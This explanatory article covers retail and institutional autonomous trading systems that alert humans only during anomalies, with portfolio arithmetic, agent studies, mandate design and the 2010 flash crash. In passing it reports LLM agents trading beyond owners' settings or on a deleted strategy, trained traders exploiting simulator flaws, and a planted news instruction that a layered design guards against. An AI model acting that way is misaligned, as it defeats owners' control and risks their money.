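# Autonomous trading systems that alert humans only during market anomalies: risks and regulation

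## What an autonomous trading system is and when it calls a human

An autonomous portfolio system is software that decides what to hold and sends the orders without a person approving each trade. Professional investors have used such software for years. Since spring 2026, several retail brokers have also let customers connect a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, to an account and leave it to trade. Many of these systems run under supervision by exception, meaning that a person is alerted only when a monitor detects something unusual. Algorithmic trading is a broader legal category that also includes software that only picks the timing or price of an order a human has chosen.

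### One trading day

A hypothetical but typical system manages $10 million in fifty US stocks. At 8:00 in New York, ninety minutes before the exchange opens, it loads the previous day's prices, overnight news and new company filings, and checks that no data feed is missing or out of date. A model then calculates a forecast for each stock, such as its expected return over the next week. Another program turns the forecasts into a target portfolio, weighing each stock's expected return against the risk it adds and the cost of trading it. If the target for one stock is 3% of the account, or $300,000, and the account already holds $200,000 of it, the system has to buy another $100,000, or 2,000 shares at $50 each.

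An order is an instruction to buy or sell a stated quantity. A market order accepts whatever price is available now, while a limit order sets the worst price the sender will take. The exchange keeps waiting limit orders in an order book, which lists how many shares buyers want and sellers offer at each price. The highest price a buyer offers is the bid, the lowest price a seller accepts is the ask, and the gap between them is the spread. Suppose the bid is $49.99 and sellers offer 500 shares at $50.01, 700 at $50.03 and 800 at $50.06. One market order for 2,000 shares would use up all three levels at an average of about $50.04, and would cost $74 more than the same shares at the midpoint of $50.00. To reduce this extra cost, the system splits the parent order into ten child orders of 200 shares and spreads them over the day. If new sellers keep refilling the $50.01 level, the extra cost drops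 to $20. Liquidity is how much a trader can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much. Because liquidity is limited, a separate program handles execution, the last step after the system makes a forecast and chooses a portfolio.

Before each child order reaches the market, automatic pre-trade controls check things like its size and price. By two o'clock seven of the ten have filled, and nobody has looked at any of them. At 2:10 the price drops from $50 to $47 within four minutes, and the spread widens from two cents to forty. Whether that is unusual depends on the stock's volatility, which is how widely its returns vary, measured by their standard deviation. If daily volatility is 2%, volatility over four minutes should be about 0.2%, because volatility grows with the square root of time and the trading day has 390 minutes. The 6% fall is thirty times that. Real stocks make extreme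 moves more often than a bell curve predicts, but they don't move by thirty times their volatility on a normal afternoon. The monitor raises an alarm, the system holds back the last three child orders, and a message goes to the phone of the person on duty, who has had no part in the day's trading until now.

How long that person has to answer depends largely on leverage, the size of a position relative to the capital that backs it. The account above uses no borrowed money and is down 0.16% overall after losing $16,200 on its 5,400 shares, so the person can take a few minutes to answer. A trader who backs a $30,000 position with $10,000 has a leverage of three and would lose 18% of that capital in the same fall. Once losses have used up the required capital, the broker liquidates the position (closes it by force), whether or not anyone has read the alert.

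Systems that use a language model follow much the same steps. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which an LLM agent, a language model connected to tools it can use to act, gathers market information, stores past experience, reasons about what to trade, executes the trade and adjusts to the result. Of the 185 studies it surveys, 80 tested a system's trading actions in a backtest, a simulation, a benchmark or a live market, and only 47 of those 80 reported explicit transaction costs. That is a large gap, because a careless 2,000-share purchase can push up its own price. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) divides such agents into layers for data perception, reasoning, strategy generation and "execution with control". Limits, alarms and the call to a human belong in that last layer.

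### Where the person stands

People supervise trading software in four ways, and they differ in what happens to an order while the person is busy elsewhere.

| Arrangement | What the person does | What happens to an order meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each trade | Reads every proposed order and accepts or rejects it | It waits |
| Continuous watching | Follows the activity live and steps in if needed | It goes out |
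| Supervision by exception | Does other work until an alert arrives | It goes out, unless an alarm has paused the system |
| Review afterwards | Reads a report on past trades | It went out long ago |

In June, the US broker Interactive Brokers (2026) let clients draft trade instructions in Claude, Anthropic's language model, but required them to approve every trade. On 21 October it announced an additional option, Autonomous Trading, in which the connected AI submits orders without the client approving each one. The sample instructions include a small example of supervision by exception, in which the AI should send the client a brief on the cause if a position falls more than 7% from its 20-day high.

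In practice, customers mix the arrangements. The Hindustan Times, in an article from the Wall Street Journal, describes Colin Edsman, a hairstylist and stay-at-home father who runs several Claude agents. One scans for promising stocks, one checks open positions before each market close, and one writes a weekly performance report. The agents do much of the monitoring, and the weekly report lets him review the results afterward.

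When Robinhood (2026) opened its trading app to outside agents, it promised customers a push notification for every trade and a live activity feed. Both help someone who watches or reviews, but they aren't supervision by exception, which alerts a human only when something unusual happens. The phone makes the same sound for a routine $100 purchase as for a purchase of the wrong stock, and after a few dozen notifications most people will stop looking.

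### Why people give up approval, and what it costs them

If a human took twenty seconds to approve each order, approving the 500 child orders that the hypothetical system above could send in a day would take nearly three hours. Approving only the fifty parent orders would take about seventeen minutes. That delay matters little to a strategy with a one-week horizon, but it is too long for one that trades on news within seconds.

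Constant human monitoring is also hard to staff because cryptocurrency markets never close. Covering all 168 hours of the week with one person on watch at a time takes more than four people working forty-hour weeks. A retail customer has no one to take over while they sleep. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, quotes Robinhood pitching these customers a continuous overnight strategy that looks for opportunities "while you sleep".

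Interactive Brokers also advertises that its connected AI is disciplined and can monitor more than 75,000 stocks, options and funds. Traders in the Hindustan Times article like the discipline most. Angel Gutierrez, a full-time options trader, describes his agent as a version of himself without emotions. That seems a fair benefit, but a program will also keep applying a rule after the reason for it has disappeared.

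Higher returns are a much weaker reason. Dean Ahrens, a 19-year-old investor and content creator, told the same reporter that his account had grown from $3,000 to $8,000 in a few months, with one options trade returning over 500%. A few users who agreed to be interviewed can't show that agents make money, and a short run that includes one huge options win is little evidence even that his does. The article also cites a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper in which AI models were asked for a general investment strategy and showed no apparent advantage over passive benchmarks.

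A person who is alerted only during anomalies cannot reject an order before the system places it. By the time an alert arrives, the order that caused the problem may well have filled, and the person can only limit the damage. Oversight also covers only what the monitor measures. Someone who has ignored the system all day has to work out what positions it holds, and why, before doing anything useful.

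Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* warns that an agent can trade without confirmation if its owner has told it not to ask. In its disclosures, the company acknowledges that AI-driven strategies may "move quickly, and may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time". It still makes customers responsible for losses and for monitoring their positions, even though the product appeals to people who don't want to watch.

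### Who uses these systems

Quantitative funds, which pick investments using statistical models, have the most experience with autonomous trading systems. They typically have engineers and traders on duty, so an alert reaches someone who knows the system.

Automated advisers, or robo-advisers, serve customers who don't want to make investment decisions. The software spreads a customer's money over a mix of investments and trades occasionally to restore the mix. If something breaks, the adviser has to deal with it. Robinhood's version charges a small percentage fee, and The Information reports that it had more than 285,000 customers and $1.6 billion in assets by late April 2026, or about $5,600 per customer.

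Retail customers with LLM agents are newcomers to autonomous trading. Most connect their agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets a language model use outside data and services. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists what an agent can do, including check that a stock is tradable, simulate an order to get pre-trade warnings, and place and cancel real orders. The customer supplies the strategy in plain English, such as an instruction to buy $100 of a stock every time it falls 2% or more in a day. The agent can read all of the customer's Robinhood accounts but trade only in a separate one, which limits the loss to roughly what the customer puts in that account, at least without leverage or the riskier kinds of options. The customer is the investor, the system's operator and the only person who receives its alerts.

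### The launches of 2026

Kirui (2026), in *eToro Lets Investors Delegate Trades to AI Agents*, reported eToro's launch on 26 March. Five days later, Public (2026) called itself the first brokerage to introduce AI agents for customers' portfolios. Others soon followed, and the comparison site Finder tracked several, including the finance company SoFi's launch of Composer in late June. SiliconANGLE's *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money* (2026) covered Coinbase's entry. Charles Schwab is the most cautious of the large brokers. Its *Schwab Announces Platform Enhancements Including MCP Server* (2026) describes a pilot for selected clients who use Claude.

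| Date in 2026 | Broker and product | Does a person approve each trade? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | eToro, Agent Portfolios | No; the agent trades in a sub-account with its own budget, from $200 | Kirui |
| 31 March | Public, Agents | No; the customer approves the agent before it goes live | Finder |
| April | Moomoo, agentic trading | Agents execute trades; the article gives no approval rule | Hindustan Times |
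| 27 May | Robinhood, outside agents | Only if the customer wants it | Robinhood |
| 1 June | Interactive Brokers, Claude integration | Yes | Interactive Brokers |
| 11 June | Coinbase for Agents | No; the agent transacts within spending limits | SiliconANGLE |
| Late June | SoFi, Composer | The customer sets rules and activates them; they can be backtested first | Finder |
| Late September | Robinhood, in-app agents | Yes by default; the customer can switch it off | Hammer |
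| 21 October | Interactive Brokers, Autonomous Trading | No | Interactive Brokers |
| Fourth quarter | Charles Schwab, pilot | Yes; the client stays "in-the-loop" | Charles Schwab |

"Approval" means two very different things in these products. A Public customer approves an agent once. According to FX News Group's *Public introduces AI Agents for portfolios*, the agent then acts as soon as its conditions are met. A Schwab client, by contrast, stays involved in every trade.

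Some safeguards were also announced before they were available. Finder says Coinbase lets users set strict limits on trade size. But The Block's *Coinbase for Agents sets up dedicated accounts for AI bots* quotes the company's announcement, which said a maximum trade size was coming "soon".

Accounts differ on whether Robinhood's in-app agents ask for confirmation before a trade by default. Roberts describes confirmation as something users can opt for, but it is on by default according to both Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* and Hammer's (2026) *Robinhood bringt KI-Agenten ins Depot*. The company's own page is the better source. It also lists "Loops", the feature for continuous or scheduled trading, as still to come. Hammer adds that Loops could carry out orders even in extreme volatility, when a sleeping owner would most want trading to pause.

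In April, Gong thought the most likely near-term outcome was "bounded autonomy", with agents serving as supervised co-pilots and constrained execution tools within human decision-making. The later launches only partly fit that description, because brokers have limited the money agents can trade with, through separate accounts and budgets, but several have made human judgment on each trade optional.

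Adoption is growing from a small base. The Information reports that Robinhood customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July, and Roberts puts the total at over 150,000 by late September. That equals about half a percent of Robinhood's roughly 29 million customers. Many of the early accounts were experiments, and a Robinhood vice president told The Information that some customers seemed to use them mainly for research.

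finanzen.at's *Would You Let an AI Agent Trade Crypto for You?* (2026) reports that agents use Robinhood's tools 30 million times a day, which would count every price check. That is far more believable than 30 million trades. Roberts also writes that agents are "transacting" on Robinhood nearly 30 million times a day, but this can hardly mean trades, because it would come to 200 a day for each account and almost three times the 10.7 million daily trades that Schwab reports for its entire business.

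Moomoo's US chief executive, Neil McDonald, estimates that agents could execute about 20% of the broker's trading volume by the end of 2026. This is a company's forecast about its own new product, and no measured share seems to be available yet.

### A strange market or a broken system

The person who opens the 2:10 message must first work out whether the market has changed or the system has failed. In a market anomaly, the data are correct and the software works as intended, but prices, spreads or volumes have moved outside the range its builders planned for. A malfunction, such as a frozen data feed, a duplicate order or an agent misreading its instructions, can happen in a calm market. Robinhood's disclosures mention both, warning that strategies may do badly in certain market conditions and that agents may act on outdated information.

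A market anomaly and a system fault can look identical on the screen. A $47 price, for example, may be real or an error in the feed, and comparing it with a second, independent price source will usually settle which. The next check is to compare the system's list of orders and holdings with the broker's. If the prices and records all agree, the market is the more likely cause.

The response to a malfunction is fairly routine. The person stops the software, cancels its open orders, checks the broker's records to see what the account holds, and then deals with any unintended purchases. Leaving the system running is dangerous because the same error may affect its next order.

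Stopping everything may be the wrong response to a market anomaly. The system chose these holdings deliberately, and some may offset the risk of others, so a halt midway through a pair of trades can leave one side exposed. Selling everything at once is also expensive. With a forty-cent spread, selling 5,400 shares at the bid brings in $1,080 less than selling at the midpoint, or twenty cents a share. Even that estimate assumes there are enough buyers at the bid, which is optimistic after such a fall. The person might do better to sell slowly, hold, or let the system resume with smaller limits. A market anomaly and a technical fault can also occur together, as when a burst of real selling overloads a data feed and the software starts trading on outdated prices.

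The sample alerts in Interactive Brokers' announcement all concern markets, such as a jump in the volatility implied by option prices or a position down 7%. Neither alert would catch an agent that bought the wrong company's shares if those shares rose. If a customer relies on the trading agent itself for alerts and the laptop it runs on crashes, the alerts stop along with the trading.

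## How the system chooses and trades a portfolio

Each trading day, the hypothetical system makes forecasts, uses them to set a target portfolio, and then places small orders to reach it. Each step uses the numbers from the step before without checking them. If the risk estimate is too low, the order is too large, and nobody notices unless it breaks a limit or sets off an alarm.

### Forecasts, risk and weights

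A forecast can come from a simple rule. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that ranks about 160 stocks by their gains over the past one and three months and aims to hold the top ten, on the assumption that recent winners will keep rising for a while. Other systems fit a statistical model to prices and company accounts, or have a language model read the news and return a score. To estimate risk, a system usually calculates each asset's volatility and the correlations between assets from past returns. Correlations matter because two stocks that tend to fall on the same days protect a portfolio less than two that don't.

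The textbook way to combine these numbers is the mean-variance rule, which goes back to Harry Markowitz's 1952 work on portfolio selection:

w = (1/γ) Σ⁻¹ μ

- w is the list of weights, the share of the portfolio to put in each asset. Whatever is left over stays in cash.
- μ (mu) is the list of expected excess returns, meaning returns above what cash earns.
- Σ (sigma) is the covariance matrix, a table of risks. Its diagonal holds each asset's variance, which is its volatility squared. Each other entry is the product of two assets' volatilities and their correlation.
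- Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of that table. Multiplying by it is the matrix version of dividing by risk.
- γ (gamma) is risk aversion, a number the owner picks. Doubling it halves every position.

These weights maximize the portfolio's expected excess return minus γ/2 times its variance. Suppose a stock fund has an expected excess return of 4% and a volatility of 20%, a bond fund has 2% and 10%, their correlation is 0.2, and γ is 4. The variances are 0.04 and 0.01, and the covariance is 0.2 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.004. The rule then comes down to two equations, with w₁ for the stock fund and w₂ for the bond fund:

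0.04 w₁ + 0.004 w₂ = 0.04 / 4 = 0.01

0.004 w₁ + 0.01 w₂ = 0.02 / 4 = 0.005

The solution is 20.8% in the stock fund and 41.7% in the bond fund, with 37.5% left in cash. The bond fund gets twice the stock fund's weight, despite having half the expected return, because its variance is a quarter as large.

If both volatilities double while the forecasts and the correlation stay the same, every entry in Σ becomes four times as large, and the weights fall to a quarter of their previous values, 5.2% and 10.4%. For a $100 million portfolio with $62.5 million in the two funds, the system has to sell about $47 million of them, with no human decision. The calculation is the same whether the market has actually become more volatile or a few bad prices have inflated the volatility estimate.

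Forecasts are the rule's weakest input. Raising the stock fund's expected return from 4% to 5% lifts its weight from 20.8% to 27.3%, but an investor is unlikely to have enough data to tell which forecast is right. Even with 25 years of returns, the estimated average annual return of a fund with 20% volatility has a standard error of four percentage points. Designers therefore cap the weights or use only part of the forecast. The system built by Jia and colleagues does both: it sets weights mainly by a stock's rank, so the top stock gets no extra weight for leading by a wide margin, and it limits each position to 25% of the portfolio at the time of the decision.

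### Trading costs and speed

Target weights don't reflect the cost of the trades needed to reach them, and that cost can erase much of a strategy's advantage. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026) cites a one-year, five-stock reproduction of TradingAgents, a widely copied team of LLM agents. The reproduction's Sharpe ratio (return above cash divided by volatility) was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after.

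Most systems therefore leave small gaps alone. If the stock fund in the example drifts to 18.8%, two points below its target, closing the gap is worth about $3,200 a year for a $100 million portfolio, based on the rule's penalty for risk. Buying the necessary $2 million of the fund costs $4,000 if trading costs are 20 basis points (0.2%), so it is better to wait.

The same arithmetic supports the $47 million sale only if volatility stays high. Selling costs about $94,000, and under the rule the reduction in risk is worth about $1.9 million a year, or $7,400 per trading day. Volatility therefore has to stay high for thirteen trading days to justify the sale, or for about twenty-five if the system later buys everything back. A simple system does not estimate how long the spike will last, because it is built on the assumption that the near future will look like the recent past.

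Next the system chooses how fast to sell. Selling quickly pushes the price down, which traders call price impact, while selling slowly leaves the unsold part exposed to market moves, which is price risk. The stock fund's share of the sale is $15.6 million, and its volatility has doubled to 40% a year. Suppose that selling this amount evenly over one hour costs 40 basis points in price impact, and that the impact is proportional to the selling speed.

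| Time taken to sell | Price impact | Price risk (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $62,500 | $89,000 |
| 4 hours | $15,600 | $178,000 |
| Full 6.5-hour trading day | $9,600 | $227,000 |

Taking four times as long to sell a position cuts the impact cost to a quarter and doubles the price risk. The impact cost is certain, while the price can move either way, so the best speed depends on how much uncertainty the owner will accept. Higher volatility raises price risk, which leads an execution algorithm to sell faster. But buyers often pull back when volatility rises, and a fast sale then costs more than the algorithm's estimate for calm markets.

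Trades the system fails to make also affect its next decision. Early versions of Jia and colleagues' system sold only part of the positions they were exiting, so the account could hold more than its target of ten stocks. Anyone checking a portfolio against its strategy may therefore find leftover positions.

### Rules, trained policies and language models

Gong divides financial automation into three generations (algorithmic, machine-learning and agentic) and argues that they differ in how much of the decision process they automate. The visibility of that process matters just as much to a supervisor.

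| Design | What a person can inspect | What a person can constrain |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules with an optimizer | Every forecast, risk estimate and weight; the same inputs give the same orders | Any weight, directly in the optimization |
| Reinforcement learning | Inputs and actions, but usually no forecast or risk estimate in between | The reward during training, and the permitted actions afterwards |
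| LLM agent | Prompts, tool calls and written reasons, which may not explain the trade | The tools it can use and the orders they accept; written instructions work less reliably |

An optimizer can make serious mistakes, but a person can trace them. If it sells $47 million of assets, a person can check the log to see which volatility estimate changed and by how much.

In reinforcement learning, software trades in a simulated market and adjusts its parameters to earn a higher reward, typically profit minus penalties for risk and cost. It can learn weighting and execution together, which is hard to do with a formula, but there may be no risk estimate to look up after a large sale. The software can also learn to exploit flaws in the simulator, such as orders that always fill. Other kinds of trained models have a similar weakness. *AlphaCrafter* (2026) compared trading methods on historical data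 and then on a broker's paper account, which simulates trades at live prices. Machine-learning methods that had done well on the historical data did much worse in the paper account, especially an LSTM, a neural network for sequences.

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) found a problem with relying on the plain-English reasons LLM agents give, even though those reasons make them look like the easiest of the three to supervise. In 45% of the turns in which the agents opened a position, they wrote down how far the price was from the level that would trigger liquidation. They sized these positions just like the others and ended up with more liquidations (5.8% against 1.2%). Their choices were also hard to repeat. When the researchers ran the same 280 situations three times and forced a trade each time, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice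 in 35% of them and two Qwen models in roughly 90 to 95%. The changed choices performed no worse, but a supervisor who reruns a puzzling decision may well get a different one.

Some designers combine language models with fixed rules. *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (Feng, Lau and colleagues, 2026) presents Steward, a system in which nine LLM agents run a portfolio of US stocks and funds. One agent sets target weights, and ordinary code calculates the orders. Only two of the agents read raw headlines and company filings. An instruction planted in a news story would have to get through a structured report, the code's risk limits and a separate risk-checking agent before it became an order.

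In Jia and colleagues' design, the language model has much less power. Its score for company news is one part of a composite that makes up only 5% of the weighting formula. In a replay of past dates, the researchers also let a second LLM analyst set the cash reserve, and it chose 5% on nearly every date. A fixed 5% reserve produced about the same return without any calls to the model. The margins of error are wide, but the replay shows no clear benefit from giving the model this extra control.

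### How DXRG's agents sized their trades

Barton and colleagues have by far the largest record of what such agents do. They work for DX Research Group (DXRG), which runs both platforms they studied. On DX Terminal Pro, users put real ether, a cryptocurrency, into 3,505 vaults in February and March 2026. For 21 days, an agent in each vault traded twelve memecoins, which are tokens whose value rests mostly on attention. The agents all used the same Qwen model, and about every five minutes each could buy, sell or do nothing.

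DXAP, the successor, had 500 to 599 user-created agents between June and mid-August, with 91 to 117 active at a time. They traded perpetual futures, contracts that track an asset's price without an expiry date and allow leverage. Most agents had paper accounts that started at $10,000, though a few users traded small amounts of real money. On both platforms, users set five sliders, including ones for risk, trade size and trading frequency, and could add a strategy in their own words.

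The researchers sorted 6,400 closed DXAP positions into six bands by the asset's volatility over the previous 24 hours. Leverage did not vary with volatility.

| Volatility band | Hourly volatility | Median leverage | Liquidation rate | Median return in basis points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calmest | 0.31% | 5.0 | 0.7% | −10.6 |
| Second | 0.49% | 5.0 | 2.2% | −34.3 |
| Third | 0.70% | 5.0 | 4.6% | −44.5 |
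| Fourth | 0.94% | 5.0 | 3.9% | −49.0 |
| Fifth | 1.22% | 5.0 | 3.6% | −54.9 |
| Wildest | 1.75% | 5.0 | 4.3% | −98.2 |

Under the mean-variance rule, a portfolio would hold about 1/32 as much of an asset that is 5.7 times as volatile, if the forecasts were unchanged. But DXRG's agents kept the same leverage and tended to take larger positions in more volatile assets. With leverage of five, a fall of roughly 20% uses up all the capital behind a position. That fall is thirteen daily standard deviations for assets in the least volatile band but only 2.3 for those in the most volatile band, where it can happen in an ordinary bad week.

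The liquidation rate jumps by the third band and then levels off. With only 205 liquidations in total, the differences among the upper four bands may be noise. Liquidations ended 3.2% of positions but accounted for 74% of gross losses. Nearly two thirds of the liquidations came from positions that chased recent price moves with the trading-frequency slider at its maximum, which made up only about 11% of all positions. The same strategy had no liquidations in 411 positions at lower frequency settings.

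Barton and colleagues conclude that the system around the model determines behavior more than anything users write. Much of the evidence supports this. Each step up on the risk slider was associated with 0.425 more leverage, and differences between agents accounted for 60% of the variation in leverage. The screen layout also mattered, since agents saw only the day's top three gainers and picked the third-ranked asset 1.75 times as often as the fourth.

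Configuration outweighed most written instructions, but DXAP agents largely followed specific leverage figures that users named in their text (the rank correlation was 0.84). When text conflicted with the trading frequency slider, the result depended on the platform. On DXAP, strategy text routinely overrode the slider, so agents traded far more often than their owners had set. On DX Terminal Pro, the slider took precedence, and insistent text raised trading only within the slider's bounds.

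### Whether the agents made money

Neither DXRG fleet showed any skill at predicting prices. On DX Terminal Pro, the median vault ended with about half its stake and only 16% finished in profit. The platform deliberately charged a high fee of 2.3% on every swap. At that rate, fifteen round trips with the whole balance would halve an account even if prices never moved.

DXAP's agents would have lost money even without fees. By late July, they had lost $217,000 at a common fee rate, and would have lost $148,000 with no fees. Over four days in August, 41% of their completed trades made money, compared with 50% for retail traders on Hyperliquid, the exchange whose prices DXAP used. This comparison is rough because it covers only 353 trades by agents against 16,009 by people, and the people came from a leaderboard, which may favor good traders.

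Poor exits cost the agents a lot of money. About 43% of their positions were up by at least 3% at some point within 24 hours, but nearly half of those still closed at a loss. When the researchers recalculated the same trades with a rule that closed each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain, the result improved by 39 basis points per position, mostly because the rule prevented very large losses. But even the best of the sixteen exit rules they tried did not make a profit.

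The paper accounts left out several costs of real trading. Every order filled at the current price, with no slippage (the gap between the price a trader expects and the price they get). The accounts never paid or received funding, the regular payments between holders of long and short perpetual futures. They also liquidated positions roughly twice as late as the real exchange would have. Funding could have improved or worsened the results, but slippage and earlier liquidation would almost certainly have worsened them.

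DXRG builds platforms, so its advice to improve the machinery around the model before the model itself serves its own interests. Outsiders can also see only summaries of the raw DXAP logs. But the company reports that its own users' agents lose money, and it lists three earlier findings that it had to retract. The reported losses are easier to trust than DXRG's explanation for them, because most of its findings about settings are correlations.

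Public contests with real money support the same conclusion. The startup Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each in October 2025 for the first season of its Alpha Arena. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists final balances from $12,231 for Qwen3 Max to $4,126 for GPT-5. Together the six lost about 30% in just over two weeks.

In the next season, eight models traded US technology stocks in four contests. According to Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*, they lost about a third of the money overall and finished in profit in only six of 32 results. ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* quotes the organizer as saying that Grok 4.20 made money in all four contests and gained 12% on average, which would account for four of the six profits. In one contest it made 158 trades, while Qwen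 made 1,418 under the same prompt.

Business Standard also cites the blog Flat Circle, which counted eleven such arenas. In every arena, at least one model made money, but the median model did so in only two. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, told a reporter that giving an LLM money and just letting it go is "not a thing yet". ThinkAdvisor (2026) published the remark on 6 May, when eToro and Public were already selling roughly this kind of service.

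Some live tests had better results. *When Agents Trade* (2025) reports that LLM agents often beat simply buying and holding the same stocks and cryptocurrencies, but results varied widely. One agent design lost 38.7% on Tesla shares with GPT-4.1 and gained 21.9% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. In *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?*, a six-week test on live currency markets at the University of Hong Kong, Jiang, Li and colleagues found that Qwen, Kimi and Seed made gains, GPT and GLM roughly broke even, and DeepSeek, MiniMax and Claude had larger losses. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) tested models over fifty days of live trading in stocks and prediction markets and found that those that did well in one market didn't necessarily do well in the other.

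The most impressive return comes from Jia and colleagues, whose paper-trading account gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, against 14.4% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. But fixed rules replaced the LLM analysts throughout, so the result is not evidence that language models can trade. It reflects how ten fast-rising stocks performed in a good half-year. The account's largest drawdown (its fall from a previous peak) was 26.8%, against the fund's 6.3%, and its Sharpe ratio was lower than the fund's.

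Feng and colleagues ran Steward on a paper account for 102 trading days with no human in the loop. When one sector fell by 24.6%, the system limited its loss to 0.3%. This is evidence that its risk controls work, but it comes from a single episode.

Models do better in benchmarks on past data. In *StockBench* (2025), most models slightly outperformed a buy-and-hold return of 0.4% over four months chosen to avoid leaks from their training data, with several returning a little over 2%. All had smaller drawdowns than buy-and-hold. In *AI cannot pick stocks*, Klement (2026) discusses a test on Chinese shares from 2024 to April 2026 that hid the companies' identities so that models couldn't use memorized information about them. Qwen 3.6 Plus returned 85.3% against 36.9% for the index, while Kimi lost 24.2%. Klement still thinks AI is some way from improving stock picking.

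Luck could account for most of these differences. A portfolio with annual volatility of 60%, which is plausible for leveraged technology stocks, moves by about 12% in two weeks through chance alone, as much as the Alpha Arena winner's average gain. DXRG ran identical setups on schedules fifteen minutes apart, and in one pair the first lost $88 while the second made $21. So far, the live tests give an owner no good reason to expect an LLM agent to beat the market, and their results strongly support limiting how much it can lose.

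### Writing the mandate

A mandate is the written statement of what the system may do with the money. This one would suit the $100 million portfolio made up of a stock fund and a bond fund.

| Clause | Example |
|---|---|
| Permitted assets | The two funds and cash; no derivatives and no short selling |
| Position caps | At most 30% of capital in the stock fund and 60% in the bond fund |
| Leverage cap | Total holdings of at most 90% of capital, so no borrowing |
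| Volatility scaling | Reduce holdings if estimated portfolio volatility exceeds 8% a year |
| Reserved to a person | Selling more than $25 million in a day, adding an asset, restarting after a pause, changing the mandate |

Every clause in the owner's instructions should contain something a program can check, such as "at most 30%" instead of "moderate risk", which a language model has room to interpret. On DX Terminal Pro, owners who wrote concrete, numerical instructions were profitable 4.2 times as often as the median, though careful owners may also have done better for other reasons. Limits on single trades aren't enough without a limit on the total. Robinhood's sample instruction to buy $100 of a stock whenever it falls 2% in a day has no such limit, so after thirty such days the customer has put $3,000 into a stock that keeps falling.

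Volatility scaling needs a leverage cap because, without one, it builds the largest positions in the calmest markets, often shortly before volatility rises. If both volatilities in the example halved, the mean-variance rule would quadruple the weights, to 83% and 167%. The portfolio would then hold assets worth two and a half times its capital, and would have to sell most of them as soon as volatility returned to normal.

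When volatility doubles and forecasts stay the same, the mean-variance rule cuts positions to a quarter, which would mean selling $47 million in the example. A rule that only keeps the portfolio's risk constant cuts them in half and would sell $31 million. To keep risk constant, DXRG's agents would have had to reduce leverage from five in the calmest band to about 0.9 in the most volatile.

For each trade, Steward places a stop order, which sells automatically if the price falls to a set level, and sizes the position so that hitting the stop would lose at most 0.5% of the account. By default, the stop is below the purchase price by twice the stock's average daily price range. A stock that typically moves 2% a day gets a stop 4% down and can take up at most 12.5% of the account, while one that moves 5% a day gets a stop 10% down and can take up at most 5%. Feng and colleagues also cap each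 position at 20%, each sector at 40% and the whole portfolio at 90%, and the system stops buying after a 3% loss in one day. The code enforces these limits, so no prompt can loosen them.

The owner should also check the clauses for conflicts. When both volatilities double, the example portfolio's volatility rises from 6.5% to 12.9%. The system can sell $25 million without asking, which brings volatility down to about 7.7%, just under the 8% ceiling, and a person decides about the other $22 million. If the threshold were $15 million, the mandate would both require the system to sell more and forbid it from doing so. The sliders and strategy text on DXRG's platforms conflicted in a similar way, and the owners probably never knew which would take precedence.

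Agents can also keep trading on old instructions. One DXAP agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy its owner had deleted, and was still citing that strategy three weeks later. A change to the mandate therefore has to be made in the agent's stored memory as well as on the settings page.

Some decisions should stay with a person however well the system trades. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026), DXRG's earlier paper on the vaults, lists the powers owners kept: funding the vault, withdrawing unused money, changing the strategy and settings, pausing the agent and ordering an emergency liquidation. A system that rewrites its own prompts needs one more restriction. Steward reviews its results every quarter and can revise the instructions of most of its agents, but the form it uses to propose changes doesn't let it name the risk limits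 or the agents that enforce them.

For each reserved decision, the mandate also has to specify what the system does if nobody answers. Otherwise, whoever wrote the software makes that choice for the owner. In the example, the system could hold the remaining $22 million until someone responds, or sell it slowly over the next few days.

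## What past crashes show about automated trading

The faster a market can fall, the less time a person has to respond to an alert. In October 2016 the pound lost almost 9% against the dollar in 38 seconds. Other crashes took several minutes, which is enough time for someone already at a screen but often not for someone who has to be called to one. In the four crashes described here, most of the software worked as designed. Errors inside one firm, such as Citigroup's mistaken order of May 2022 or Knight Capital's faulty software release of 2012, are a different problem.

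### 6 May 2010, minute by minute

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US stocks were already falling and liquidity was thinning. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company, which press reports identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index, and selling it protects a stock portfolio against a general fall in the market. The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the US futures and securities regulators. It says the fund's algorithm was programmed to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

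The algorithm was set to sell nine percent of market volume, so it sold faster when volume jumped. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) reports that an average of 2.4 million contracts a day changed hands on the three days before 6 May, or about 5,900 a minute. At nine percent of that volume, the algorithm would have needed two hours and twenty minutes to finish. On 6 May it sold 35,000 contracts in the first thirteen minutes, five times as fast. Execution algorithms often use volume as a stand-in for liquidity because the two usually rise together. In a panic they don't, because volume also counts contracts that traders are buying and reselling within seconds.

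| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The sell algorithm starts. Fast traders, long-term buyers and arbitrageurs (who profit from price gaps between markets) buy the contracts |
| 2:41 | Fast traders begin to sell what they have bought, and the price falls about 3% in four minutes |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | Fast traders trade over 27,000 contracts, many with each other, but add only about 200 to their holdings |
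| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1% of the morning's level. The exchange pauses trading for five seconds |
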